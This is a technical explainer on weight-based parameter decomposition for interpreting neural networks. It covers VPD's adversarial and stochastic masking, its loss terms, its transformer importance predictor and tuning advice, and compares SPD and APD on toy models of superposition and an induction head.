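Explanations that pass the combination test can also be combined. Suppose the set S₁ explains the output on the input x₁, and the set S₂ explains the output on x₂. The test requires every set that contains S₁ to give the right output on x₁, so the union of S₁ and S₂ must do so too. For the same reason, the union gives the right output on x₂.

For the matrix W, piece A explains the input (1, 1) and piece B explains (1, −1), and together they give the right output on both. The lookup table doesn't have this property, because its first two components together have the weights (5, 4), which give 9 instead of 5 on the table's first input and 13 instead of 8 on its second.

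In principle, a researcher could explain single predictions, combine those explanations into an account of one behaviour, such as closing brackets, and keep going until the account covers the whole network. Making this possible is one of the main reasons Bushnaq and colleagues insist on such a demanding ablation test. They aren't sure their current decomposition is robust enough, because they don't know how much robustness combining explanations requires.

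### From causal importances to masks

To run the strictest test, we need a way to turn causal importances into permitted ablations. Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the following formula in the SPD paper, and VPD uses it too:

m = g + (1 − g)r

Here g is the subcomponent's causal importance on this token, r is a number between 0 and 1 that we are free to choose, and m is the resulting mask. If g is 1, the mask is 1 whatever r is, so the subcomponent stays. If g is 0, the mask equals r and can be anything from 0 to 1. If g is 0.4, the mask can be anything from 0.4 to 1; for example, r = 0.5 gives a mask of 0.7. We take g as given until the next section, which explains how a second network learns to predict it and how the masks enter the training losses.

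Each token position has its own masks, so the ablated model uses slightly different weight matrices at each position. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the ablated model's output to stay close to the original model's for every choice of r at all positions. The decomposition of the example model starts with 38,912 subcomponents, so a 512-token text has about 20 million values of r to set. Nobody can check every combination, so researchers must choose which ones to try.

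Setting every r to 0 makes each mask equal to its subcomponent's causal importance. This is called causal importance masking. It is a form of the all-together test because it removes all subcomponents with an importance of 0 at the same time.

### Random masks and their blind spot

SPD uses stochastic masking, which draws each r uniformly at random between 0 and 1, so that every kind of combination has some chance of coming up over a long training run. If the average error over all possible masks were exactly zero, no combination could fail. In practice, the error is never exactly zero, and the average can be small even when a few combinations cause very large errors.

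Suppose a network has 100 parts that are supposed to be unimportant on some input. Half of them add 0.1 to a score and the other half subtract 0.1, so in the full model they cancel out. A random mask between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and the variances of independent parts add up. The typical error (the standard deviation) is therefore

0.1 × √(100/12) ≈ 0.29.

The worst choice keeps the 50 positive parts and removes the 50 negative ones, which gives an error of 50 × 0.1 = 5.0, about 17 times the typical error. Random sampling will almost never find an error close to this, because the chance of an error of even 2.5 is less than one in a quadrillion. The gap also grows with the number of parts. With 10,000 parts of the same size, the typical error is 2.9 and the worst is 500.

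### Searching for the worst masks

VPD adds adversarial masking, in which an optimizer searches for the values of r that do the most damage. The optimizer, or adversary, can only change the masks within the range that the causal importances permit, so it can't touch a subcomponent with an importance of 1. The search method is projected gradient ascent:

1. Start with some values of r and run the ablated model.
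2. Measure how far its output is from the original, and compute how this error changes with each r.
3. Move each r a little in the direction that increases the error.
4. If any r is now below 0 or above 1, set it back to 0 or 1. Then repeat from the first step.

In the example with 100 parts, suppose random starting masks give an error of 0.3. If we use the squared error and a step size of 1, the first step raises the masks of the positive parts by 0.06 and lowers those of the negative parts by the same amount. Since all 100 changes push the score in the same direction, the error rises to about 0.9. It reaches about 2.4 on the second step and the maximum of 5.0 on the fourth.

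A real network is much harder to search, because the effect of one mask depends on the others and the optimizer can get stuck. The error the optimizer finds is only a lower bound on the worst case, so "robust" means robust to a search of a certain strength. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model holds up somewhat against a search of 20 steps, but not against one of 160 (a later section gives the measurements). Bushnaq and colleagues call their search relatively primitive and suggest that it could concentrate on promising combinations, such as the subcomponents that are important on other inputs in the same batch.

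They tested whether adversarial masks help by training a second decomposition of the same model without them, leaving everything else unchanged. Adversarial training greatly improved the ablated model's predictions when r was small, that is, when the unimportant subcomponents were almost completely removed. One would expect random masks to be weakest here, because training with them alone hardly ever covers this case. The average random r is 0.5, and the chance that 100 independent draws are all below 0.1 is one in 10¹⁰⁰. They compared only one run of each kind, so the results don't show how much the benefit varies between runs.

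Bushnaq and colleagues also report that after training without an adversary, a search could find masks that gave a worse-than-random reconstruction of the output. A decomposition can therefore do well on random masks and still leave out parts the output depends on.

### Why complete robustness is too much to ask

The 100 parts also show what is wrong with an unrestricted adversary. Their effects are small and almost always cancel out, so most people would leave them out of an explanation. But if we require the error to stay at or below 1.0 for every mask the adversary could choose, we can leave at most 10 positive and 10 negative parts open to ablation. Removing 11 parts with the same sign would change the score by 1.1. We would have to call the other 80 parts important, even though random masks on all 100 would exceed the limit only about once in 2,000 tries.

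Bushnaq and colleagues expect something like this to happen in networks with superposition. In theoretical models of superposition, a network can have more circuits than neurons but use only a few circuits on any input. The inactive circuits still add a little noise, but the noise from different circuits is unrelated and mostly cancels. An unrestricted adversary can remove the inactive circuits whose noise is negative and keep those whose noise is positive, so that the remaining noise adds up and becomes larger than the signal.

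Removing the right combination of inactive circuits does change the network's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore say that these circuits are somewhat involved in the computation, and that an explanation without them is only mostly faithful. But their involvement matters only for extremely rare combinations of ablations, and omitting them makes the explanation far shorter, so Bushnaq and colleagues think it is worth leaving them out for most purposes.

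### One set of masks for many inputs

As a compromise, they make the adversary use the same values of r for every input in a batch. The noise from an inactive circuit may be positive on one input and negative on the next, so masks that exploit it on one input will mostly fail on the others. A real flaw in the decomposition should show up on many inputs, so it should remain easy to exploit.

Suppose each of the 100 parts adds 0.1 on half of the inputs and subtracts 0.1 on the other half, and the pattern of signs on one input is unrelated to the pattern on any other. If the adversary tunes r to one input, it still gets an error of 5.0 on that input, but the same masks typically give an error of only about 0.5 on any other. By contrast, if the pair of parts that add +3 and −3 do so on every input, removing one of them causes an error of 3 on every input in the batch, so a shared r exposes them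 as well as a separate r for each input would.

Sharing makes the adversary likely to miss a flaw that matters on only one or two inputs in a batch, because such a flaw has little effect on the batch's average error. Someone studying a rare behaviour may care about exactly this kind of flaw.

Bushnaq and colleagues would ideally use one r for the entire dataset, but this would take too much computation during training. Instead, every token position in every slot of the training batch has its own r, which carries over from one batch to the next. The text in each slot changes at every training step, and the adversary updates r only three times per step, so it has little time to tune r to any one text. They call this approach efficient but not principled, because the adversary could get stuck and stop finding flaws. To catch this, they evaluate the decomposition separately, sharing one r across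 each evaluation batch and starting a new search for each batch.

How much robustness a decomposition needs is still an open question. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the answer should depend on how people will use the decomposition. For example, someone might want to remove a model's knowledge of biology by ablating the subcomponents that are important only on biology texts. They would choose what to ablate based on what the subcomponents do, so their choice is very unlikely to match the random noise on some unrelated text. Even if it did, the model would misbehave only on that text. A systematic flaw in the decomposition, however, could damage the edited model on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

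This is a reasonable standard for editing, where one can list the planned ablations and test them directly. It is harder to apply when joining thousands of small explanations into an account of the whole network. The union of many explanations keeps a large and varied set of subcomponents that nobody picked in advance. There is no established way to tell how strong an adversary the decomposition must withstand for every such union to work.

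## Training the parts and a predictor of their importance

VPD trains the write and read vectors of every subcomponent at the same time as a second neural network, which predicts each subcomponent's causal importance at each token. The target model's weights stay fixed.

### One training step

Bushnaq and colleagues trained on batches of 64 texts with 512 tokens each, so one step covers 32,768 token positions. A step goes as follows:

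1. Run the target model on the batch. Save its output probabilities and the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. Feed these activations to the predictor, which returns a causal importance g for every subcomponent at every position.
3. At each position, draw a random whole number from 1 to 24 and pick that many matrices to mask. The others keep their original weights.
4. Draw a random r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, set its mask to m = g + (1 − g)r, and run the ablated model.
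5. Run the ablated model again with the adversary's stored values of r, and adjust these values to increase the error. Do this twice.
6. Run the ablated model with the adjusted values.
7. Compare the outputs from steps 4 and 6 with the target model's output, using KL divergence, and add three penalties.
8. Update the subcomponents and the predictor to reduce this total. Update the adversary's r a third time, to increase the error from step 6.

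Nobody knows the true importances, so the predictor can't be trained on correct answers and learns through the masks instead. Suppose a subcomponent has g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, so its mask is 0.6. Raising g to 0.3 would raise the mask to 0.65. If the larger mask brings the output closer to the target model's, the gradient pushes g up, while the penalties push it down.

Subcomponents with an importance of 0 also keep learning, because a random mask still lets half of their contribution through on average. In APD, only a fixed number k of top-ranked components received gradients. The right k is usually unknown in advance, and Bushnaq and colleagues found that APD's results depended heavily on the value chosen.

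### The five terms of the loss

The total loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the formulas below, N is the number of token positions in the batch, and s is the sum of gᵖ over these positions for one subcomponent. The exponent p changes during training.

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Average KL divergence with the adversary's masks | 0.5 |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Average KL divergence with random masks | 0.5 |
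| Importance minimality | (1/N) Σ s, summed over subcomponents | 0.0002 |
| Frequency minimality | (1/N) Σ s log₂(1 + s), summed over subcomponents | 0.0001 |
| Delta penalty | Mean of the squared entries of Δ = W − UVᵀ | 10,000,000 |

Without the adversarial term, a search can find permitted masks that ruin the output, as described in the previous section. The stochastic term mainly keeps training from stalling early. It also keeps the subcomponents from becoming robust to the worst masks while performing worse under ordinary ones.

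Importance minimality keeps the predictor from returning 1 for every subcomponent on every input. If the predictor did that, all masks would be 1 and the ablated model would match the target model, but the importances would carry no information. Frequency minimality keeps one subcomponent from performing several unrelated functions, as explained below.

The Delta penalty shrinks the part of each weight matrix that the subcomponents leave out. VPD defines this part, Δ, as the original matrix W minus the sum of its subcomponents. Δ has a fixed importance of 0 and its own mask, which both the random draws and the adversary can set. The reconstruction losses should therefore prevent the network from relying on Δ. But in practice those losses never reach zero, and Δ can have any rank, so a complicated computation could remain in Δ without appearing among the subcomponents. The penalty is meant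 to rule this out.

At the end of training, the stochastic loss was 0.24 and the adversarial loss was 0.57. The two minimality penalties added 0.22 to the total after weighting. The typical entry of Δ was only about 0.0015, but the Delta penalty still added about 24.0 out of a total of 24.62, so the total alone gives almost no information about the other four terms.

About 205 subcomponents had an importance above 0 at a typical position (a later section examines this count), so each added roughly 0.22/205, or 0.001, to the loss. In practice, then, a subcomponent is "unimportant" if protecting it from ablation would lower the weighted reconstruction loss by less than about 0.001. Different loss weights would change this threshold.

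### Why the exponent p falls during training

Ideally, the importance penalty would count the subcomponents with nonzero importance. A count has no useful gradient, because it stays the same when an importance g falls from 0.8 to 0.7. The sum of gᵖ is a smooth substitute that gets closer to a count as p approaches 0. But Bushnaq and colleagues had found larger values such as p = 2 much easier to train with, so VPD starts p at 2.0 and lowers it steadily to 0.4 by the last step.

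With p = 2, the penalty on an importance of 0.1 is 0.01, a hundredth of the penalty on an importance of 1. The penalty hardly affects such small values, so many subcomponents stay slightly important. With p = 0.4, the penalty on an importance of 0.1 is about 0.40, so keeping it must reduce the other loss terms by much more than with p = 2.

Lowering p also changes how the method treats redundancy. In the earlier example with the output min(1, A + B), the method can give one part an importance of 1 or both parts 0.5. With p = 2, the penalty for two halves is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, which is lower than the penalty of 1 for a single part. With p = 0.4, the penalty for two halves rises to about 1.52, so using a single part gives the lower penalty. The two penalties are equal at p = 1, which the run reached at step 250,000 of 400,000. Training can therefore spread importance over several candidates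 early on, but later favours choosing between them.

### One subcomponent with two jobs

Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents in their decompositions had two unrelated jobs. Such a subcomponent did one job when the dot product of its read vector with the activations was strongly positive, and the other when it was strongly negative.

For example, suppose a subcomponent has the read vector (1, −1) and the write vector U. On French text the incoming activations are (1, 0), so it adds U. On computer code they are (0, 1), so it subtracts U. This subcomponent could be split into two with the same write vector, one with the read vector (1, 0) and the other with (0, −1). These add up to the original, and each outputs zero on the other's inputs. But the original also has rank one, so restricting subcomponents to rank one doesn't force the split.

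Importance minimality doesn't favour it either. Say French and code each make up a quarter of the positions in a batch, and all importances are 0 or 1. The choice is then between one subcomponent used half of the time and two used a quarter of the time each:

| | Positions where important | Importance term | Frequency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One subcomponent | 16,384 | 0.5 | 0.5 × log₂(16,385) ≈ 7.0 |
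| Two subcomponents | 8,192 each | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 2 × 0.25 × log₂(8,193) ≈ 6.5 |

Splitting leaves the importance term unchanged and lowers the frequency term. With the weights from the example run, the combined penalty drops from 0.00080 to 0.00075. The drop is small, but the two options reconstruct the output equally well, so the reconstruction loss doesn't counteract it. If both jobs were always needed at the same positions, splitting would double both penalties, and the subcomponent would stay whole.

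A theoretical construction called ping-pong superposition has the same problem on a larger scale. It fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide, with only one circuit active at a time. Groups of eight circuits start or end at the same neurons, so each group sums to a single rank-one matrix. Without the frequency penalty, VPD's training would not favor separating the eight circuits in a group.

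The logarithm has a rough justification in terms of description length. Suppose we store each of a subcomponent's numbers with b bits, so that rounding errors shrink in proportion to 2⁻ᵇ. Rounding adds error at every position that needs the subcomponent, so the total error grows with the number of such positions. To keep the total below a fixed limit, the number of extra bits must grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they chose this form largely because it worked in experiments, and they aren't confident that it is the best one.

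The penalty does not depend on whether two jobs are related. If a subcomponent does the same thing for two kinds of input, and its read vector divides as cleanly as in the French and code example, splitting it also lowers the loss. The reconstruction losses prevent only splits where the new pieces interfere with each other's inputs.

The effects of the two minimality weights also overlap. The penalty for each use of a subcomponent is 0.0002 + 0.0001 × log₂(1 + s). For a subcomponent important at 1% of the positions in a batch, the penalty is about 0.0010, and four fifths of it comes from the frequency term. Raising the frequency weight therefore increases the penalty on nearly all subcomponents. A larger batch does too, since doubling its size adds about 0.0001 to the penalty for each use.

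### The importance predictor

In SPD, every subcomponent had its own tiny MLP, with 16 hidden neurons in most of the experiments. The MLP's only input was that subcomponent's activation before scaling by the length of U. This took little compute, but the MLP had to give the same importance to any two positions with the same activation, so it could not have distinguished the two occurrences of "bank" in the earlier example.

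VPD uses one large transformer for all subcomponents. At each position, it takes the activations entering all 24 matrices, rescales each set to a standard size, and joins them into one list of 27,648 numbers. A learned matrix reduces the list to 2,048 numbers. Eight transformer layers process these, and a final matrix turns the result into 38,912 outputs, one for each subcomponent.

The predictor's attention is bidirectional, so unlike in the target model, each position can use information from later positions as well as earlier ones. This makes sense for predicting importance, because a key or value computed at one token may matter only if a later token attends to it. A subcomponent's predicted importance at a given token can therefore change when more text follows.

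The predictor's final outputs can be any number, but importances must lie between 0 and 1, so a hard sigmoid replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. This function is flat outside that range, which makes some errors impossible to train away. If the raw output for a needed subcomponent is −0.3, a small change leaves the importance at 0, so the gradient is zero and training can't correct the error.

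VPD therefore uses two "leaky" versions:

- For the masks, the importance is still exactly 0 when the raw output is negative. During the gradient calculation, 1% of the gradient passes through anyway, but only if it would push the raw output up. Gradients in the other direction would make the output more and more negative without any effect on the masks.
- For the minimality penalties, the function has a slope of 0.01 above 1. A raw output of 1.4 counts as 1.004, so the penalties can still pull it down.

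SPD had a real slope of 0.01 below 0, so a raw output of −5 gave an importance of −0.05, and the mask could also be negative. A negative mask reverses a subcomponent's contribution instead of removing it. Bushnaq and colleagues found that this made training unstable and caused most of SPD's spurious splitting under strong importance penalties. The next section discusses this splitting further.

### An adversary that carries over

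The adversary has a value of r for every subcomponent and leftover matrix at each of the 32,768 positions, about 1.3 billion values. It updates them with Adam, a standard optimizer that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Bushnaq and colleagues used, one update typically changes a value of r by about 0.01 if its gradient keeps the same sign.

At three updates per training step, r needs around 33 steps to move from 0 to 1. By then its slot in the batch has held several dozen texts, so r can reach an extreme only if moving it in the same direction does damage on most of them. A fresh search on every batch would need many more runs of the model to get as far.

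Both the random and the adversarial masks apply only to the matrices picked in step 3. SPD masked all matrices in one run and then one layer at a time in separate runs, because the combination worked better than either alone. With 24 matrices, masking each separately would take 24 extra runs per training step. Picking a random number of matrices takes only one run and allows for any number from one to all 24. But the number is drawn separately at each position, so almost no run masks every matrix at every position.

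### What changed from SPD

| | SPD | VPD |
|---|---|---|
| Training masks | Random | Random and adversarial |
| Matrices masked | All in one run, then one layer at a time | A random number at each position |
| Predictor | A tiny MLP per subcomponent | One transformer for all subcomponents |
| Negative masks | Possible | Impossible |
| Exponent p | Fixed, at 1 or 2 in the toy models | Falls from 2.0 to 0.4 |
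| Penalty on frequent use | None | Frequency minimality |
| Leftover weights | Penalized, but absent from the ablated model | Penalized, and present with their own mask |

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the adversarial loss and the frequency penalty the main changes. They report a separate comparison only for the adversarial loss, so it is hard to say how much each of the other changes contributes.

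### Tuning a decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues recommend that people decomposing other models keep the two reconstruction weights at 0.5, which sets the scale for everything else, and not change the schedule for p. The importance weight and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning.

| Setting | Example run | How to choose it | Signs of a bad value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weight | 0.0002 | Tune early; very sensitive | Too high: the decomposition collapses and reconstructs poorly. Too low: too many subcomponents are important at once |
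| Main learning rate | 0.00005, falling to a tenth of that | Tune for each model | Depends on the model |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | Retune when the main learning rate changes | The adversarial loss is low in training, but a fresh search finds large errors |
| Frequency weight | 0.0001 | Start at half the importance weight | Too low: fewer subcomponents, with several jobs each |
| Delta weight | 10,000,000 | Raise it tenfold at a time | Too low: the subcomponents together don't reproduce the model. Far too high: the other terms train badly |
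| Number of subcomponents | 38,912 | At most about twice the number that end up in use | Too low: some mechanisms have no subcomponent of their own |

Because the frequency weight adds to the overall pressure, raising it may require lowering the importance weight. To choose the number of subcomponents, they suggest doing a trial run with too many, then looking at each one's average importance on a logarithmic scale. A sharp gap usually separates those in use from those that are practically dead. Counting how often a subcomponent has any importance at all works less well, because dead ones often have tiny, meaningless values. The example run started with nearly four times as many subcomponents as ended up in use, so starting with more than they advise apparently doesn't ruin a run.

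The most important number to monitor is the error under a fresh adversarial search. As a rule of thumb, the number of search steps times the adversary's learning rate should be about 2, so a 20-step search would use a learning rate of 0.1. In the example run, the fresh search reached an error of 0.93 on evaluation data, compared with 0.57 for the persistent adversary at the end of training. The stochastic loss was almost the same on training and evaluation data (0.24), so the gap probably comes from the stricter search rather than from overfitting to the training texts.

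The other main number is L0, the count of subcomponents with an importance above 0 at a position. It should be far below the rank of the original matrices, which is 768 for a typical MLP matrix in the example model. If a matrix needed 700 subcomponents on a typical token, the decomposition would hardly simplify anything. L0 starts high and falls as p decreases, so a high value early in training isn't a reason to stop. At that stage, the importance penalty is a better guide to the final L0 than the current L0 is.

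Another useful check is to run the model with all subcomponents present and Δ removed, which shows whether the subcomponents add up to the target model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest two more from their work on SPD. The first is whether at least some importances reach 1 on most inputs. If they don't, the importance weight is probably too high. The second is to insert a known mechanism, such as an identity matrix, into the model and see whether the decomposition recovers it.

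### What a run costs

The example run took 400,000 steps, after a 400-step warm-up that fitted the subcomponents to the original weights. At 32,768 tokens per step, it processed about 13.1 billion tokens, a quarter of the 52.4 billion used to train the target model. But each token takes much more compute, because VPD trains far more parameters than the target model has. The subcomponents have about 121 million parameters, and the predictor has about 539 million, judging by its dimensions.

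Training a network takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. By this rule, training the target model took about 2.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, and training the predictor alone took about 4.2 × 10¹⁹. The four ablated runs in each step bring the total to perhaps 7 or 8 × 10¹⁹, three to four times as many as training the target model took. A chip that sustains 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need a little over four days.

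The adversary also uses a lot of memory. Adam stores two running averages for each value it updates, so the adversary's 1.3 billion values and their averages come to about 3.8 billion numbers. At four bytes each, they take up about 15 gigabytes, more than the predictor and the subcomponents need under the same assumptions.

These figures are for one successful run. A new model usually requires adjusting six settings, so the search for good values could easily take more compute than the final run. Larger models will probably also need a larger predictor, and deeper ones may need more adversarial updates per step. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model on only a narrow set of texts, which could take much less compute but would miss the subcomponents that matter on other texts.

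### Relying on a predictor that nobody has interpreted

The predictor is about eight times the size of the model it is meant to help explain, and nobody has interpreted it. An obvious objection is that VPD replaces one black box with a larger one. The predictor might do much of the computation itself and encode the result in its selection of subcomponents.

Similar worries come up with sparse autoencoders. If only a very complicated function can find a feature in a network's activations, it is doubtful that the network itself represents it. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that parameter decomposition is less vulnerable to this problem and should work with any method of predicting importances. The predictor only sets a lower limit for each mask and adds nothing to the ablated model's activations, so the target model's architecture must still produce the output from the masked pieces.

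This defence is good, but it depends on the strength of the ablation test. The predictor receives activations from the last layer, which already contain most of the information about the target model's answer. If the importances served directly as masks, the predictor could select a few subcomponents that push the output towards that answer and switch off any that would interfere. With VPD's masks, it can only protect subcomponents from ablation, and the output must stay right whether the others are present or absent. To the extent that the decomposition fails this test under strong adversaries, the predictor can still use its information about the answer to select subcomponents that produce it, whether or not the target model uses them.

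It is also easier to detect when the predictor underestimates importance than when it overestimates it. If the predictor gives a needed subcomponent an importance of 0, some ablation will damage the output and the reconstruction loss will rise. If it gives an unneeded subcomponent an importance of 1, the mask is always 1, so training never ablates that subcomponent and only the minimality penalties counter the error. A high predicted importance is therefore weaker evidence than a low one, and a poor predictor will tend to make the network look less sparse than it is. A researcher can check doubtful cases by ablating the subcomponents directly. For a single prompt, a researcher can also skip the predictor and optimize the importances directly, as a later section describes.

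Bushnaq and colleagues call the predictor's architecture relatively simple for such a demanding task, and expect better designs to give more accurate importances. They also suggest that, instead of nearly all-or-nothing values, a future predictor could output the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter. One decomposition could then give either a short, rough account of the network's prediction or a longer, more exact one.

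Even an accurate predictor identifies only which subcomponents the model needs on a given text, not why it needs those rather than others. To know in advance which subcomponents the model will use on a new text, a researcher has to run the predictor, or study where each subcomponent is important and find a simpler rule for it.

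## Checking the procedure on models whose mechanisms are known

A correct decomposition must reproduce the network's output well, but a decomposition that does so can still have the wrong pieces, as the lookup table showed. Nobody has a list of a language model's true mechanisms to compare the pieces with, so researchers first try each method on toy models. These networks are small enough, and their tasks simple enough, that researchers can work out beforehand which pieces a method should find.

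### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test is the network from earlier sections that squeezes five features into two hidden dimensions and then restores them. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2022 as a toy model of superposition. It computes

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

where W has two rows and five columns, one column per feature. Features are rarely active; in the SPD experiments, each is zero 95% of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. As before, an input with one active feature needs only that feature's column of W. A perfect decomposition therefore has five components, each with one column of W and zeros everywhere else. Braun and colleagues also trained a version with 40 features and 10 hidden dimensions.

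They score a decomposition with two numbers. For each column of W, they find the component whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The direction score is the cosine of the angle between the two columns, averaged over all columns of W. The length score is the length of the component's column divided by that of the original, also averaged over all columns. Both are 1 for a perfect decomposition. For example, if W has the column (0.6, 0.8) and the component has (0.54, 0.72), the direction score for that column is 1 but the length score is 0.9.

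| Model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD got the directions almost right (a cosine of 0.998 is an angle of about 3.6 degrees), but its columns were 7 to 11% too short. Since the components still add up to W, the missing part of each column must be in the other components. Braun and colleagues suspect that interference between features makes the target model's output noisy, and that each component picks up a little of the other columns to reproduce this noise. APD's complexity penalty probably also contributes, because shrinking a component reduces the penalty, as does lowering its rank.

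SPD doesn't need that penalty, because its pieces have rank one by construction. It penalizes importances instead. These can shrink too, but an importance of 0.95 only means the mask may go as low as 0.95, and the weights keep their size.

The two scores can't show whether a method has divided W, because an APD decomposition with W as its only component would score 1 on both. Plots of APD's components show that it did divide W. SPD has to divide W, because each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix whose columns all lie along one line, so matching five different directions takes five subcomponents. In the small model, SPD had 20 subcomponents and left 15 of them with negligible weights.

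APD was also fragile on the five-feature model. To make it work, Braun and colleagues had to estimate each component's importance from the decomposed model instead of the target model, a change that didn't help anywhere else. They attribute this to the large amount of interference in only two dimensions. SPD found the right columns with different random seeds and took less tuning.

### An identity matrix in the middle

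A good method should also leave a computation whole if it has no smaller parts. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues put an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the two halves of the toy model:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀIWx + b)

In the small version, I has rank two, so representing it takes two rank-one pieces, and the network should need both on almost every input. These two and the five columns of W make seven subcomponents. The larger version should have 40 + 10 = 50.

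Splitting I into five pieces, one per feature, would be wrong, even though only one piece would then seem necessary at a time. A transcoder, a wide and sparse network trained to imitate a layer, can do something similar. Given more units, it can divide even a very simple operation more and more finely, a problem known as feature splitting.

The pieces have to add up to the original weight matrix, so we can't give each feature its own piece that passes it on in full. Suppose the five features lie in evenly spaced directions in a plane, and each of five pieces passes on one direction in full. Their sum is then 2.5 times the identity matrix. If we shrink the pieces until they add up to the identity, each passes on only 40% of its own feature's signal, and the other four have to supply the remaining 60%. The network would then need all five pieces on each input, so two pieces are better.

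SPD found seven subcomponents in the small model and 50 in the large one. The direction scores for W were again 1.000, and the length scores were 0.992 and 1.031. APD failed to find the right mechanisms.

### More functions than neurons

Braun and colleagues designed another toy model to compute more functions than it has neurons. It takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, most of them zero, and should return

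yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ)

for each. A fixed random embedding gives every input its own direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. The stream already carries xᵢ to the output, so the single MLP has to add 100 ReLU functions with only 50 neurons. It could do this by giving each of 50 functions its own neuron and ignoring the rest, but the trained network does better than that by using several neurons for each function and reusing them.

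The MLP's input matrix should contain 100 mechanisms, one for each function, and both methods found them. To check which neurons a piece uses, the researchers multiplied how strongly each neuron reads from input i by how strongly it affects output i, then compared the result for the piece with the result for the whole network. SPD's pieces matched the network closely, while APD's showed the same shrinkage as before.

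Braun and colleagues also removed a random half of APD's components many times. The output hardly changed when they kept the components for the active inputs, and the error rose a lot when they removed them. But some components also carried part of a second function, so removing them raised the error whenever the input for that second function was active. One cause was that APD keeps k components for a batch as a whole. On some batches k was larger than the number of active inputs, which made APD more likely to spread one function over several components.

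The two methods give different results for the output matrix. APD split it into about 100 parts, one for each function. SPD found 50 subcomponents, nearly all of which are important whichever input is active, so they form a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues say they weren't sure in advance which result was right. They prefer SPD's, partly because it reconstructs the computation more cleanly, and they attribute APD's result to a badly chosen k.

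It is a little circular to judge a method by a toy model's known mechanisms and then use the method to decide what those mechanisms are. But there is an independent reason to believe SPD's result here. In the superposition model, a ReLU at the end removes the small signals that leak between features. In this model, nothing nonlinear follows the output matrix, so the leaks remain in the output, and removing the parts that belong to other functions would change that output.

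### Functions spread over several layers

The same task can test whether a method finds mechanisms that span multiple layers. Braun and colleagues divided the 50 neurons between two MLPs, and Bushnaq and colleagues added a version with three MLPs.

| Network | Functions | Neurons | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One MLP | 100 | 50 | One component per function, some with part of a second | One input subcomponent per function; one output component of rank 50 |
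| Two MLPs | 100 | 25 + 25 | Similar, with more components that mix two functions | The same structure, across both layers |
| Three MLPs | 102 | 17 + 17 + 17 | Too sensitive to its settings | The same structure across three layers, with an output component of rank 51 |

APD was not easier to tune on the three-layer network, although Braun and colleagues had hoped it would be on larger networks because they had fewer problems with their larger toy models. The size of APD's components was also a problem. The two matrices of the one-MLP network have 100,000 weights, so the 130 components that APD trained on it contain 13 million numbers at full size. SPD's 100 subcomponents per matrix take only 210,000.

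SPD's results on the deeper networks weren't perfect either. They depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. In the two-layer network, the pieces used their neurons slightly too strongly, and Bushnaq and colleagues don't know why. They suggest several reasons for SPD's advantage over APD, including the removal of k and the complexity penalty, but they made all these changes at once.

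### When a strong penalty split a mechanism

SPD still needs a suitable weight for the importance penalty. In an ideal network, where idle mechanisms have no effect at all and training is free of noise, even a tiny weight above zero would be enough. To see what happens in practice, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the one-MLP network with several different weights, then activated one input at a time and recorded the importances:

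- With too low a weight, several subcomponents of the input matrix were important for the same input.
- With a suitable weight, each input had one subcomponent of the input matrix, and the output matrix had the expected 50.
- With too high a weight, the output matrix broke up into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per input, many of which also had small importances for other inputs. The largest importances fell far below 1, and the reconstruction error was high.

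Most of those 100 pieces have a recognizable function, so without an expected answer, one could easily mistake them for a more detailed decomposition. The high error and the lack of importances close to 1 would be the warning signs.

In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to the negative masks described in the previous section. SPD had allowed importances slightly below zero, on the reasoning that if a subcomponent doesn't affect the output, reversing it should be as harmless as removing it. When they changed the sigmoid to keep masks from going below zero, the splitting largely disappeared, even with a high penalty weight.

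The mask formula suggests one way this could happen. With m = g + (1 − g)r and a random r, the average mask is (1 + g)/2, so a subcomponent with an importance of 0 is still half present on average. If it results from a false split, it adds an error to the output on inputs where it should be inactive, and the reconstruction loss therefore counteracts the split. A negative importance lowers the average mask, to zero at an importance of −1. SPD's penalty counted negative importances as 0, so it did not discourage them. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the predictor's raw output would have to reach −100 for an importance of −1, and the masks would also vary more.

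### An induction head

None of these networks processes a sequence. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* extended SPD to transformers and tested it on one with two attention layers, a single head per layer and no MLPs.

Each sequence in this task consists of random tokens from a vocabulary of 128, plus a marker that appears once at a random place and again at the end. The model has to predict the token that followed the marker the first time. If the marker is #, the answer for "7 4 # 9 2 5 #" is 9. An attention head that completes repeated patterns in this way is called an induction head.

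The expected circuit has two steps. In the first layer, the 9 attends to the marker before it and picks up the information that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker uses that information to attend to the 9 and copies its identity. This predicts the position at which each matrix is needed.

SPD's original importance predictor can't use a token's position or the other tokens in the sequence, so the researchers added a small attention layer with learned position information before each subcomponent's MLP. They trained and tested the decomposition only on the prediction for the last token.

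| Matrix | Where the circuit should need it | Average number important there | Distinct subcomponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 query | The 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 1 key | First marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 1 value | First marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 2 query | Final marker | 1.00 | 1 |
| Layer 2 key | The 9 | 1.00 | 1 |
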